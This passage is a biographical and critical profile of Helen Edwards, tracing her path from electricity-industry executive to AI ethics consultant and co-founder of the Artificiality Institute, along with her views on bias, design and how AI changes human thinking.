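# Helen Edwards, co-founder of Artificiality and Sonder Scheme

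## From electricity companies to an AI research firm

Helen Edwards is a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who spent the first part of her career as a technology executive in the electricity industry. She and Dave Edwards, her husband and business partner, co-founded the Artificiality Institute, a nonprofit organisation that studies how people experience AI and how it changes their thinking. The couple host the Artificiality Summit in Bend, Oregon, and are visiting researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Tunnell (2026), in *årtificiality with Helen & Dave Edward*. In 2026 she began publishing a book, *Stay Human*, in weekly chapters, according to Product Impact Podcast's *Helen Edwards*. She is not the Fermilab physicist Helen T. Edwards.

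### Three electricity companies

Edwards worked for two electricity companies in New Zealand and one in California. According to Lucid Meetings' *Helen and Dave Edwards*, she was chief information officer of Transpower, head of corporate venturing at Meridian Energy and head of emerging products at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). That profile appears to have come from the couple themselves, but it has some support from Delaney and Lauf, co-presidents of the business news site Quartz, who named the same three employers when they announced that they had bought her company. As buyers, they had reason to check. They wrote that she had led innovation and technology strategy at those companies, with responsibility for smart grids, renewable energy and electric-vehicle technology.

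Her published biographies list no degree, university or job dates. The closest she comes to describing her education is telling the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law (2020) that she was "originally an engineer".

Transpower owns and operates New Zealand's national high-voltage electricity grid. Cobus Nel, its head of information technology, said in CIO New Zealand's *Experimentation and iteration is a core part of problem solving* that large critical infrastructure companies like Transpower are typically risk averse. Nel took up that post in 2014, according to CIO New Zealand's *CIO50 2022 #25*, so Edwards probably held hers before then. Nel's department had 165 staff by 2022, which gives a rough idea of the job, though it may have been smaller when Edwards held it.

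Meridian Energy generates about a third of New Zealand's electricity, all from renewable sources, and sells power to homes and businesses, according to its *About us* page. Edwards worked there in corporate venturing, where a large company usually invests in young businesses, or starts its own, to get early access to technology that could change its industry.

PG&E is a privately owned utility under state and federal regulation. In 2010 it supplied energy to 15 million people and was installing what PG&E (2010) described as the largest network of automated meters in North America. The meters sent gas and electricity readings automatically and allowed the company to connect or disconnect customers remotely and restore power faster. Edwards's biographies do not link her to the metering programme by name, but it was part of the move towards a smart grid that her job titles point to.

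A smart grid adds sensors and software to the electricity network so that operators can track changes in demand and adjust supply to match. PG&E says it also helps manage wind and solar power, whose output varies. Doing this well requires good forecasts of the weather and of demand from millions of customers, and the AI of the 2010s was best at forecasting from large amounts of past data.

### From the grid to AI

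Edwards described her route into AI in The Developing Life Podcast's *Examining AI Through The Human Lens with Helen and Dave Edwards*, an interview that appears to date from 2024. She and Dave met through work in clean technology. She had spent her career on the power grid and its new technologies, and his had included solar and wind. They began by helping people think through what would happen as the grid moved away from fossil fuels, but they became more interested in the software that a smart grid would need, and then in AI. She also did some work for a Silicon Valley company that was trying to apply AI to the grid. According to the programme's introduction, the two began working together in 2009 and started in AI in 2012.

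Helen Edwards said the couple moved beyond electricity because young people about to start college asked what they should study if robots were going to get the jobs. The couple answered with a large study in 2016. Much of the public debate at the time was about two forecasts of automation, one from Oxford and one from McKinsey. Dave Edwards recalled that the press had misread the Oxford figure, reporting that machines would replace 47% of jobs when the researchers had written that automation would affect them.

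The Edwardses built their own forecast from the bottom up, starting with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' database of jobs and their component tasks. They compared it with their projection of which tasks, skills and capabilities AI could handle at the time and how those abilities would develop. Dave described the total as "similar but different". They then looked for the fields of work that would be hardest to automate.

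Helen Edwards's chief conclusion was that AI learns from historical data and therefore "can never handle truly unpredictable, truly novel situations", which remain a job for people. She went on to describe several kinds of work that fit this rule:

- judging biological and environmental hazards
- reasoning about physical space, as in architecture
- coaching and negotiation in complicated settings, such as managing a group of therapists as opposed to being one
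- financial decisions in which the mathematics leaves room for more than one answer

The method cannot support the word "never". The couple fed their own forecast of AI's abilities into the calculation, so the resulting list of safer work depends on that forecast, and the limits they saw in the systems of 2016 may not apply to later ones. Dave Edwards pointed out that the database also has gaps, because it holds only what people report doing at work. As career advice, the list was more useful than a percentage of jobs at risk because it gave a student options to choose between. Helen Edwards still considered the main conclusion relevant when she gave the interview, well after the release of ChatGPT.

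### Intelligentsia.ai

The couple's first company in this field was Intelligentsia.ai, a San Francisco startup that sold research on AI to business executives. According to Delaney and Lauf, an annual subscription included research reports, company profiles and an email newsletter. It cost $250, according to Talking Biz News's summary of a report by Peter Kafka of the technology site Recode. The firm was very small when Quartz bought it. Digiday's *Quartz plans to double commercial team in the UK to 20* counted two research analysts, evidently the founders themselves.

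The AI its subscribers needed to understand was mostly predictive. A predictive system learns patterns from past records and produces a forecast, score or category, such as a city's electricity use tomorrow or a judge's likely ruling. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or other content on request. To use predictive AI, a business first had to find a decision worth predicting and data for the system to learn from, whereas an employee can use a chatbot just by typing. In Pondering AI's *Minding Our Minds with Helen and Dave Edwards*, Dave Edwards called what he and Helen first studied "massive predictive systems" and said they had wanted to know what using such systems would be like and how they might change people's work and relationships.

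This partly explains why an executive in 2016 would pay for a guide. Kevin Delaney, who was also Quartz's editor-in-chief, told Digiday that executives were struggling to work out what the technology was and whom they should work with. Company profiles help fairly directly with the second question. In *Mobile news and other areas Quartz will focus on in 2017*, an interview with the trade site Journalism.co.uk, he added that companies knew they needed to apply AI but had trouble "getting traction in it". Delaney had just bought the firm and was preparing to sell something similar, so he had good reason to talk up the demand. Neither he nor the founders said how many subscribers there were.

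Dave Edwards had the more obvious background for this kind of publishing, because research analysts ordinarily write reports and company profiles. He had been a research analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, covering internet, software and clean-technology companies. According to Digiday, he worked there under Mary Meeker, later a well-known venture capitalist. He had also been an equity analyst at ThinkEquity and a venture capitalist at CRV, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast Beauty at Work. According to Lucid Meetings, he had been head of consumer strategy at the solar company SunPower.

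Before that, he led product marketing for applications at Macromedia and at Apple, where, he told The Developing Life Podcast, he was the first product manager of the video-editing program Final Cut Pro. He remembered taking early demonstrations to Hollywood, where professional editors expected the program to destroy their trade because it would let anybody edit film cheaply. The editing bays that people once rented by the hour did disappear, he said, but millions of people now use such tools. He offered the story as a reason to take such fears seriously without assuming the worst, but doubted how far it applies to AI, since no earlier tool could make decisions or produce content by itself.

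Helen Edwards had worked inside large companies of the sort that Intelligentsia.ai hoped to advise, and had been responsible for bringing new technology into them. She had been the chief information officer of a national grid, experience that very few people writing about AI for executives in 2016 had.

### The sale to Quartz

Quartz bought Intelligentsia.ai in January 2017. It was the four-year-old site's first acquisition, and Delaney and Lauf gave no price in their announcement. Kafka reported the purchase on 18 January (Nieman Lab, 2017). Quartz already had about 20 million readers a month and two reporters covering AI and automation under the heading "Machines with Brains".

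Biographies of the couple often name a different buyer, Atlantic Media. Both founders' entries on Ghost, a directory of online publications, do so, as does Dave Edwards's own profile, Circle's *Dave Edwards*. The two versions describe the same transaction, since Atlantic Media owned Quartz in 2017 and Adweek reported the buyer at the time as "Atlantic Media's Quartz". Quartz changed owners the following year. Fortune (2018) reported in July that the Japanese company Uzabase had agreed to buy it, and the price was $86 million, according to Nieman Lab's *Publishers are going to live or die based on their relationship with* (2019).

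In the short term, Quartz wanted the Edwardses to write for the site and supply its technology reporters with research. In a 2020 interview with the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, Helen Edwards discussed one subject from this period, the use of AI to forecast legal decisions. A researcher she spoke to had focused on the judge, as the person with the most say in a case, and found that software could forecast the judge's rulings. Edwards argued more broadly that organisations normally aim their algorithms at people with less power, such as defendants or employees, but that the decisions of judges and managers also leave a record, which analysts can search for bias.

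The larger plan was a paid product on AI for business readers, though accounts of it from early 2017 differ slightly. According to Talking Biz News, Delaney told Kafka that it would be something "adjacent" to what Quartz already covered, not exactly a dedicated AI research service. According to a Digiday article that Roush (2017) picked up on 27 January in *How Quartz is looking for revenue opportunities*, the product was due to launch within a couple of months, but Quartz had yet to choose between a subscription and one-off sales. Journalism.co.uk then described the project as a subscription-based research service. In that article, Delaney said that Quartz's ordinary articles on AI would stay free and that the new material would go deeper for business readers.

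It is unclear what became of the product. According to Lucid Meetings, the couple "led the publication's AI information platform" before they left, which suggests that Quartz built something, but the profile gives no product name, launch date or number of customers. When Quartz opened a paid membership at $99 a year in late 2018, Digiday's *'It's a relationship'* mentioned a hardcover book and a cryptocurrency newsletter among its earlier attempts to earn money from readers, but no AI service. Most likely, the product never reached the market in the form Delaney had described, or it sold too little to be remembered a year later. The Quartz AI Studio was a separate project that helped journalists use machine learning in their reporting.

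The couple's biographies also omit the date they left Quartz. They joined in January 2017, and Artificiality was founded in 2019, according to The Developing Life Podcast, so they had most likely left by then. By April 2020 Helen Edwards was giving interviews as the founder of Sonder Scheme, a small company that ran talks and workshops on the design of AI.

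## Sonder Scheme and the design of ethical AI

Besides its talks and workshops, Sonder Scheme offered an online set of tools for planning AI products. In April 2020 Edwards told the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law that the tools were meant to bring more people and ideas into the earliest stage of design. She thought most companies left questions of fairness to their data scientists, so she tried to reach the leaders, warning them that a careless system could bring legal trouble and damage the company's reputation. Free advice was already available, but she said that anyone who searched for "ethical AI" would find an overwhelming number of checklists, frameworks and principles, many of which did not help people decide what would be fair in a given case.

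The couple's consultancy, Sonder Studio, was probably Sonder Scheme under another name, although neither seems to have said so publicly. Clutch, a directory of service companies, lists Sonder Studio as a firm of two to nine people in Bend, founded in 2019, with its own "human-centered AI design system". Dave Edwards also gave 2019 as the starting date on The Ryan Hanley Show, in the episode *AI, Data & When to Ask the Right Questions*.

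The names Sonder Studio and Sonder Scheme overlap in 2020. An Oregon state official thanked Sonder Studio for a workshop at that year's Talent Summit, in a testimonial on Dave Edwards's profile at SpeakerHub, a directory of public speakers. The summit was scheduled for 9 March, according to Southern Oregon Business' *Oregon Talent Summit in 2020*, about six weeks before Helen Edwards gave her interview as founder of Sonder Scheme. The official may have written the testimonial after a change of name. Ownership is also unclear, since Lucid Meetings credits both Helen and Dave Edwards with creating Sonder Studio.

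### Designing for consequences

Human-centred design usually means observing how people use a product and building it around their needs rather than the designer's assumptions. Edwards thought AI called for more. Unlike a glass bottle, which stays as the designer left it, an AI product learns from data, so its behaviour depends partly on what happens after release. Through repeated interaction, a system that recommends articles or jobs also gradually affects what its users like and which options they consider. A designer of AI therefore cannot "step away and say here is my intent" when the results are bad.

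In practice, a team had to think about accountability, privacy and fairness before it built anything. It also had to decide how to divide the work between human and machine. Edwards blamed many of the worst automated decisions on a failure to do this.

Her premise about learning holds best for social media feeds and similar products, which companies update constantly from users' clicks. Many other systems stay fixed between rounds of training. Her conclusion still applies to them, because a fixed model can start doing harm when the world changes. She made this point in the same interview, advising companies with large models to measure their errors again because the COVID-19 pandemic had just made the world very different from the data existing models had learned from. She was less fair to older kinds of design, because engineers who build bridges or power grids have always had to answer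 for consequences, whatever they intended.

Clients often told Edwards that they could not foresee such consequences. She replied that many were visible at the outset, because AI tends to deepen a society's existing divisions. One of her own examples suggests that they can be harder to spot than she implied. *The quest to make AI less prejudiced* (Edwards, 2020), a guide for Quartz's paying members, describes a common American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to predict how much care they would need. Treating a Black patient's chronic condition cost $1,800 a year less on average than treating a white patient's, partly because of lower incomes and discrimination, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients of similar health. Edwards wrote that the bias was "obvious in hindsight", but the designers had missed it. A wider group of people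 might have caught it, which is the best argument for a product like Sonder Scheme's. Edwards does not seem to have published any comparison of projects with and without her tools.

### A job advertisement that misses people

In the interview, Edwards used recruitment as an example of how AI can exclude people. Someone who would have wanted a job may never see the advertisement because of bias from the employer or the platform that places it.

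Her Quartz guide gives a more detailed example, from research on Google advertisements for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. More men than women saw the advertisements, at least partly because companies selling products to women would pay more for a woman's click and so outbid the employers.

Suppose an employer offers $1 for a click from anyone, while a cosmetics company offers $1.50 for a click from a woman. The platform sells each space to the higher bidder. The employer would welcome applicants of either sex and the cosmetics company only wants customers, yet few women learn about the job. A woman who missed the advertisement cannot complain, because she does not know it existed.

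A team following Edwards's approach would ask, before building the auction, whom it might leave out. The software could then sell the ad space and count views by sex, while a person reviewed any job advertisement seen mostly by men or mostly by women. The platform would lose money whenever it turned down a higher bid, and a design workshop cannot make a company accept that loss.

### Four levels of remedy

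Edwards told the Indian Society that she had found four levels at which people could fix biased AI: technical tools, design, law and society. She thought every company should use the technical tools. For example, Microsoft retrained its face-analysis product and improved it significantly after Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how poorly such systems handled darker skin.

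Technical correction runs into trouble when people disagree about what counts as fair. The Quartz guide uses the example of an algorithm that recommends applicants for interview. Under the standard that Edwards calls group fairness, it must recommend the same share of each group. Under another, equalised odds, it must make errors at the same rates in each group:

- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unsuitable applicants whom it wrongly recommends
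- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of suitable applicants whom it wrongly passes over

Here FP and FN are the numbers of wrong recommendations and wrong rejections, and TP and TN are the numbers of correct ones.

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would do the job well. A perfect algorithm recommends exactly those people. Both error rates are zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it recommends 50% of one group and 20% of the other. To recommend 35 from each, it must pass over 15 good candidates in the first group and recommend 15 poor ones in the second. The records used to judge who is "good" may also be biased. Amazon had hired women at lower rates, and it abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from this history to downgrade women's résumés.

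Software cannot determine which standard to use, so Edwards wanted people to choose one during design, her second level. Design can also reduce errors. Josh Lovejoy, then head of design, ethics and society at Microsoft, gave her the example of a system that detects fake names in online forms. It wrongly flags many names that are hyphenated or unusually long or short because it was trained mostly on American data. Lovejoy suggested building several narrower models for different parts of the world, which is less convenient for engineers but works better for the people filling in the forms.

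Edwards reported that the most successful American legal cases had been against state governments. Michigan had used an automated system to decide 22,000 cases of suspected unemployment fraud, with an error rate of 93%. In Arkansas, disabled people lost half their benefits without notice, and nobody could explain the algorithm's decision. The plaintiffs won, but only after the harm had happened. She told the Indian Society that discrimination by AI is also hard to detect, because the law has relied on people's intuition that something is unfair.

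She was therefore interested in a proposal to monitor technology companies in real time, much as FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulatory body, monitors trading. Regulators would watch particular streams of data for signs of bias, without needing to understand the whole model. The interview transcript attributes this idea to "Markel Klein", but her Quartz guide shows that she meant Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Kearns thought monitoring could also help the companies by clearing them of blame for bias that arose partly outside their control, as in the job advertisements. He warned that regulators were decades behind the science.

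The fourth level covers action by communities and entrepreneurs. Edwards pointed to local resistance to facial recognition in cities and schools. She also pointed to Leanne Carroll, a graduate student who was working on a "Kickstarter for bias" where people harmed by an AI system could seek help.

In a companion article, Edwards argued that the most dangerous bias is that of "the more powerful over the less powerful". Her main evidence was research on forecasting judges' decisions, which she also mentioned to the Indian Society. A team from MIT and Harvard Law School had presented it in January 2020. Their model predicted with 80% accuracy whether a judge would detain a defendant for more than 48 hours, while standard models were about 65% accurate at predicting whether a defendant would miss a court date. She acknowledged that this comparison proves little by itself, since some events are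 easier to predict than others. The team's difficulty in getting data was stronger evidence, because courts varied in how much they cooperated with a study of their own judges.

### Whether ethicists change products

By early 2020, technology companies, consulting firms and the US military were hiring AI ethicists and setting up ethics boards. In "Are AI ethicists making any difference?", published by Quartz alongside the bias guide, Edwards drew on Lovejoy, Elettra Bietti of Harvard Law School, Jacob Metcalf of the research group Data & Society, and Maria Axente of the accounting firm PwC. She discussed the article with Dave on their podcast, Artificiality, on 11 March.

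Critics had accused Google and other companies of "ethics washing", or using respected ethicists to deflect questions from activists and regulators. Edwards thought this suspicion was often justified, but she also took up Bietti's warning against "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss all ethical work inside companies and so reduce it further. Lovejoy preferred to treat ethics as part of good design, which would make trained designers more useful than a separate class of ethicists.

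Edwards proposed judging ethicists by their effect on business decisions. She asked whether members of an ethics board could speak up if they concluded that the only ethical course was to abandon a product line and start again. She also asked whether a tiny improvement the board made to a product would help users more than it helped the company's reputation. She told the Indian Society that the ethicists who make the biggest difference can show a company's leaders that they changed the course of a product for a group of users.

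This is a good test because a company cannot pass it by hiring someone famous. Google's 2019 external advisory council would have struggled to pass it, since its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that the research teams could ignore. But the test undervalues prevention. An ethicist who talks a team out of a bad idea in the first week may have no changed product to show for it, even though most of the work in Edwards's own method happens at that stage.

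She also explained why many ethicists would fail. Data & Society's researchers had interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley and found that engineers often kept the power to decide whether a possible harm was realistic enough to worry about. In companies that prized speed, raising an issue could also hurt an employee's standing. Edwards saw some value in checklists because they give employees an accepted reason to slow things down. A later paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* by Ali, Christin and colleagues, described the organisational obstacles and individual risks faced by technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development.

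### Present harm and existential risk

Edwards gave little attention to the danger AI might one day pose to humanity's survival. "We put our 99.5% focus on the harm that can happen now," she told the Indian Society. She also declined to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If AGI meant a digital human, she saw no point in it, since people value AI for doing what humans cannot. She gathered from surveys that people wanted something much narrower from a robot or other embodied AI, such as reminders or simple company. "I do not think people want an AGI," she said, and she saw no evidence that it would have value. She did think a different kind of intelligence was coming, one that would complement human intelligence.

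The popularity of chatbots since 2022 is evidence against her view of demand, because people readily adopted a single system that could help with almost anything.

On existential risk, she recommended the work of someone listed in the transcript as "Alex Rutherford". She almost certainly meant Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the existential danger very seriously. He is known for the idea she described, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and so keep checking with them. Russell founded the Berkeley centre where the Edwardses later became visiting researchers.

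People who prioritize long-term risk can answer Edwards with her own principle that designers must consider the consequences before they build. On that principle, designers should take the most care with a system whose failure would be irreversible. The Michigan claimants could go to court, which would be impossible after human extinction and perhaps ineffective after people lost control of a system more capable than themselves. Safety research may take decades, so uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a reason to start early. Even a small chance of so large a loss could justify much more than 0.5% of the effort. Whether the public wants AGI also hardly matters if wealthy companies are determined to build it.

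Others have defended her priorities more aggressively. A 2024 article in Public Seminar called longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, itself a form of ethics washing, because it draws attention to problems that have little effect on how companies do business now. That may be a fair complaint about some companies' motives, but it does not show that the danger is small. The 99.5% split was sensible for a tiny firm that taught businesses to design better products, but it would be a poor rule for AI research as a whole.

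### Sonder Studio and *Make Better Decisions*

Under the Sonder Studio name, the couple moved from AI ethics towards the wider problem of making decisions with data. Sessionize's *Helen & Dave Edwards* describes the firm as an "insights and innovation consultancy" that helped leaders in technology and data plan AI strategies, design products and prepare staff for change. Projects started at $10,000, according to Clutch. Dave's SpeakerHub profile lists Starbucks, Disney, Santander and the US Department of Energy among his clients, but does not give the size or nature of most of the work. One testimonial describes a session for 500 advertising staff at The New York Times, and another is from Kevin Delaney of Quartz, which had bought the couple's previous company.

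Bitterbrush Press published *Make Better Decisions* on 29 September 2022. In it, Edwards and Edwards (2022) argue that data was supposed to make decisions easier but often makes them harder, because people fall back on intuition when they cannot make sense of it. The 228-page book contains 50 "nudges" drawn from psychology, behavioural economics and other fields. These are prompts that readers use on themselves to notice when an automatic judgement is likely to mislead them and when they can trust it, whereas a nudge in behavioural economics is usually a change in how someone else presents a choice.

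Dave told The Ryan Hanley Show that one nudge is to recognise the people behind the data and understand what the data represents. Doing so might have helped the designers of the healthcare algorithm. Helen stressed matching one's confidence to how well one understands a subject. The couple offered no six-step process because they regard good decision-making as a practice. That is probably realistic, but it makes the book's advice hard to test, since a reader who still decides badly may need more practice.

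The book seems to have received few independent reviews. Its publicity included endorsements from Michael Bungay Stanier, who wrote *The Coaching Habit*, and Barbara Tversky, a Stanford psychologist who praised it as a practical guide to a scattered body of research. Tversky had appeared on the couple's podcast that April.

ChatGPT appeared two months after the book, and by May 2023 the couple were speaking about generative AI at a Starbucks event. Soon afterwards, they began to use the Sonder Studio name less. OSU-Cascades (2024), a university campus in Bend, described them in January 2024 as co-founders of Artificiality, and by late May 2024 their podcast notes no longer linked to Sonder Studio.

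## Artificiality, from essays and a podcast to a nonprofit institute

The couple ran Artificiality alongside their consultancy for its first few years. They say it began in 2019, and by February 2020 it had a podcast as well as essays. On 4 May 2024, Edwards and Edwards still called it "a research and services business" in *Artificiality*. The weekly publication was free, and a paid Pro membership gave business leaders more advanced research. The couple also sold advice on AI strategy and managing change. Intelligentsia.ai had run much the same business in 2016 but covered fewer subjects.

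The Artificiality Institute is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, according to Ghost. Such American organisations generally pay no federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts. They may charge for events and pay their founders a salary, but cannot distribute profits to owners. What the Tech, Bend?'s notice for an October 2025 event, *Imagining a Meaningful Life with Synthetic Intelligence, an Artificiality collab*, described the couple as co-founders of the Institute, so the change probably came between May 2024 and October 2025.

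Neither founder seems to have explained the decision publicly. Perhaps their subject had moved away from what companies buy. An executive will pay for help choosing an AI supplier, but research on how AI affects people's sense of who they are has no obvious customer and looks more like something a foundation would support.

It is also unclear who funds the Institute. It charges for registration at its annual conference, but I found no breakdown of its income between tickets, donations and grants. Nonprofits of this type must make their annual tax returns public, and unless the Institute is very small, its return would show its total income and what it pays its founders. Its funding matters because it studies how AI affects people, and a large gift from an AI company could make it more cautious.

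### From explainability to the nature of life

In early 2020 the podcast covered the same topics as Sonder Scheme. An episode on 4 March discussed how a company should explain an automated decision, according to Artificiality's episode notes. A bank that rejects a loan application can give its principal reasons, such as a short credit history. It can also give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant what would have changed the result, such as an extra $5,000 of income. The applicant can act on that without understanding the model. But good advice depends on the applicant's circumstances, so the bank may need more private information to give people more control over their lives, a problem the couple called the autonomy paradox.

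Five guests appeared between 25 March and 12 May. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral candidate at the MIT Media Lab, discussed "studying up", an anthropological term for researching powerful people. Edwards had taken the same approach in her writing on judges. The other four guests worked for AI companies. Will Griffin, for instance, was chief ethics officer of Hypergiant, which based its ethics process on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Such guests knew how ethics worked inside a business, but they also had a commercial reason to suggest that their companies had ethical problems under control.

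By early 2024 the podcast had become more personal. Angel Acosta, who works on education and healing, considered whether handing mental tasks to AI leaves more room for contemplation. Doug Belshaw, an educator, described spending 24 hours prompting ChatGPT with a flood-risk report and various imagined perspectives to decide whether to buy a house. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology ethicist, saw AI as either a new tool of colonisation or a means of reviving indigenous languages. The couple still interviewed people from technology companies, including Nvidia and the sales-software firm Gong.

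The guests in spring 2025 asked much more basic questions about life and intelligence. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, appeared together on 12 March to discuss what biology and computation have in common. On 5 April, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute discussed a mathematical theory of meaning he had developed with Artemy Kolchinsky.

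Claude Shannon's standard theory of information measures how many bits a message carries and ignores what they mean. Wolpert and Kolchinsky treat information as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to go on existing. They compare the system as it is with a version in which they have scrambled what it "knows" about its surroundings:

value of the information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V measures how well the system holds itself together over a given time. For example, a bacterium may sense sugar and swim towards it. If scrambling the link between its sensors and the sugar makes it starve, the difference in V is large and the information means a great deal to the bacterium. The information is meaningless to it if scrambling makes no difference to V, however many bits are involved.

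The definition works well for bacteria but is harder to apply to people, who find meaning in music and sometimes in causes that shorten their lives. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which does not need to know the capital of France to keep running, although its owner may withdraw it if it gets too many such facts wrong. Wolpert also warned of a "distributed singularity", in which AI systems making automated contracts with one another would become mathematically impossible to predict, perhaps within five years.

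Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, argued on 7 June that computing literally evolves, through the same mechanisms as living things. He stressed what he calls allopoiesis, in which organisms change their environment to capture more energy and information. In his view, humans now do this mainly through computers. One difficulty with this argument is that engineers plan many changes in advance, which biological evolution cannot do.

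Edwards says the change of direction began before ChatGPT. She told Pondering AI that the couple realized early that how people perceive a machine is important, whether or not it is conscious, through conversations with Stephen Fleming, a British neuroscientist who studies how people judge their own thinking. They still gave some attention to their older subject, and in July 2025 they interviewed Avriel Epps, a computational social scientist who had written a book about AI bias for children aged five to nine.

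### How the couple share the work

The later guests fit Helen Edwards's own description of how she thinks. She told Pondering AI that her brain is "wired for process", so she is less interested in benchmark scores than in what happens between a person's question and the final result. She regards people and AI as parts of one system in which each changes the other. Its behaviour will be emergent, meaning nobody can work it out by studying the parts separately, and she says this makes her humble about prediction.

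By the couple's account, her main job is to read very widely and connect what she finds. Dave Edwards said that "she can link the unthinkable". He described himself as "more wired for experience", and he thinks about what a product is like to use and how somebody might design it differently. When she brings him new material, he often tells her that he does not understand it. She explains it again, and he looks for a story, a few names and a way to put it on slides. This tests each idea on an intelligent listener who has not done the reading. Before one workshop, she had developed her material with the chatbot Claude instead, and he had to help her simplify it two hours before it began.

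The couple have called themselves "artificial philosophers and meta-researchers". Meta-research usually means studying how scientists do research, but they use the word for combining findings from nine fields, including neuroscience, behavioural economics and design. They want to "make the philosophical more practical and the practical more philosophical". Someone who reads this widely can notice connections that specialists miss, but has to rely on others to judge which findings are sound, because nobody can check the methods of nine fields.

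Dave Edwards said that he and Helen sometimes remember differently who came up with an idea, and that it does not matter to them. The articles she wrote for Quartz under her own name are therefore better evidence of her individual views than anything the couple published together.

### The Artificiality Summit

The couple's conference in Bend has many of the same guests as the podcast. At the 2024 Summit, Jamer Hunt of the Parsons School of Design led the opening discussion, on scale. Hunt wrote *Not to Scale*, a book about how problems change as they grow, and he asked participants to consider AI at the level of individuals, organisations, communities and societies, and over different lengths of time. This is useful in recruitment, for example, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but she may never find a job if every employer buys the same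 software.

The 2025 Summit ran from 23 to 25 October and was limited to 150 participants, according to *Artificiality Summit*, a notice from the Technology Association of Oregon. The advertised participants included people from Amazon, Google, IBM, Netflix, Brown and Yale. Among the speakers were Agüera y Arcas, Bratton, University College London professor Geoff Mulgan and Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist who studies language models. The local meetup group What the Tech, Bend? promised two and a half days of conversation and shared meals from four of the town's restaurants.

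A small event like this makes it easier for a designer to question a neuroscientist at length. It also limits who can take part, since most people cannot spend half a week in central Oregon. The programme had strong links to Google, where Agüera y Arcas worked and Bratton was a visiting researcher in the Paradigms of Intelligence group. That does not make their ideas wrong, but a conference about living with AI also needs speakers with no connection to the companies selling it.

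Attendees seem to have published little about what they gained from the Summits. The organisers' best-known endorsement came from Don Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*: "This is not your everyday conference, and especially not the everyday AI conference." Norman had reviewed the couple's research, so he was not a neutral judge.

For 2026, the couple chose the theme "Unknowing" and the dates 22 to 24 October, according to Product Impact Pod's *Artificiality Institute*. They planned to bring together neuroscientists, philosophers, designers and business leaders to discuss how people and AI change each other. The Institute's methods include research, education and community, according to Circle, an online community platform that Dave Edwards joined in February 2026. The size of the Institute's online following is unclear.

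### "Becoming Synthetic" and unDesign

The 2026 theme resembles an idea that the couple presented on 4 December 2025 in "Becoming Synthetic: What AI Is Doing To Us, Not Just For Us", an online keynote for the Autonomous Summit. Part of the keynote introduced "unDesign", their approach to making better AI tools.

Designers have traditionally tried to remove uncertainty. A good door handle, for example, shows people whether to push or pull. The couple argue that AI tools should sometimes leave room for the unknown, the unpredictable and the unplanned, because a real encounter with something new requires uncertainty. They say unDesign "designs the space where outcomes can emerge".

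If a student asks for help with an essay on the causes of the First World War, an ordinary AI tool might produce a finished essay. One built on the couple's principle could offer two conflicting explanations and ask the student which evidence would decide between them. Neither the designer nor the student would know in advance what the essay would argue. This is slower, but the student does more of the thinking.

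The idea is much less suitable for systems that make decisions about people. Someone claiming unemployment benefit needs predictable rules and a clear way to appeal, as Edwards's account of Michigan's fraud system shows. The idea also conflicts somewhat with her rule at Sonder Scheme that designers must answer for consequences. A designer who promises only a "space" for outcomes has an easy excuse when the outcomes are bad. The two positions are compatible if the designer leaves the user's conclusions open but rules out foreseeable harm.

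Testing unDesign would also take care, because chatbots are already unpredictable and a confusing product creates uncertainty without helping anyone. In a fair trial, one group of students could write essays with the ordinary tool and another with the open-ended one, and a week later both groups could defend their essays without help. The couple do not appear to have published such a comparison.

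### The Berkeley affiliation

Both are visiting researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the introduction to Tunnell's interview on Podcast Guru, and Dave Edwards also claims the role in his Circle profile. CHAI aims to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which people have strong mathematical grounds to trust. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described it as an interdisciplinary centre focused on technical AI safety and supported by gifts from independent donors.

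Neither Helen nor Dave Edwards appears in CHAI's *Our People*, the centre's public list of its faculty, staff, fellows, affiliates, students and interns. This is weak evidence against the affiliation, because the list has no heading for visiting researchers (though it includes a few past visitors under other headings) and parts of it are years out of date. The entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, for example, still lists her move to Princeton in July 2018 as upcoming.

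The couple's work would fit in there. CHAI's affiliates include the psychologist Alison Gopnik and Brian Christian, who writes books about computing for general readers. The claim is probably true, since the founders make it openly and the centre could easily object, but the dates and duties of the post are unknown.

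## Research and writing on how AI changes people's thinking

Edwards explains much of her current work with a story about her own failure. Dave was busy when she had to prepare a workshop on how people engage with AI, so she prepared it with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Johnson writes in *She spent hours thinking with Claude*, an interview for the newsletter Untangled, that she worked for hours and felt productive the whole time. Two hours before the workshop, Dave asked what she would present. She showed him about 20 dimensions and a checklist but could not explain them.

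Helen Edwards told Pondering AI that she is prone to relying too much on AI because her mind skips "from A to D" and Claude goes along without needing the steps in between. Dave, who did need them, pointed out that she was talking about three things, a person's thinking, identity and sense of meaning, and that each could be high or low. He suggested making them the axes of a three-dimensional diagram, which gave eight combinations, few enough to explain in a workshop.

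Johnson wrote that Dave could do this in minutes because, unlike Claude, he knew how her mind works and what the presentation was for. A better prompt that described the audience and asked Claude to cut the framework to three ideas might have helped, but she would first have had to notice that she was lost.

### Blending, bonding and bending

Edwards tells people to watch for three changes in themselves, which match the three axes:

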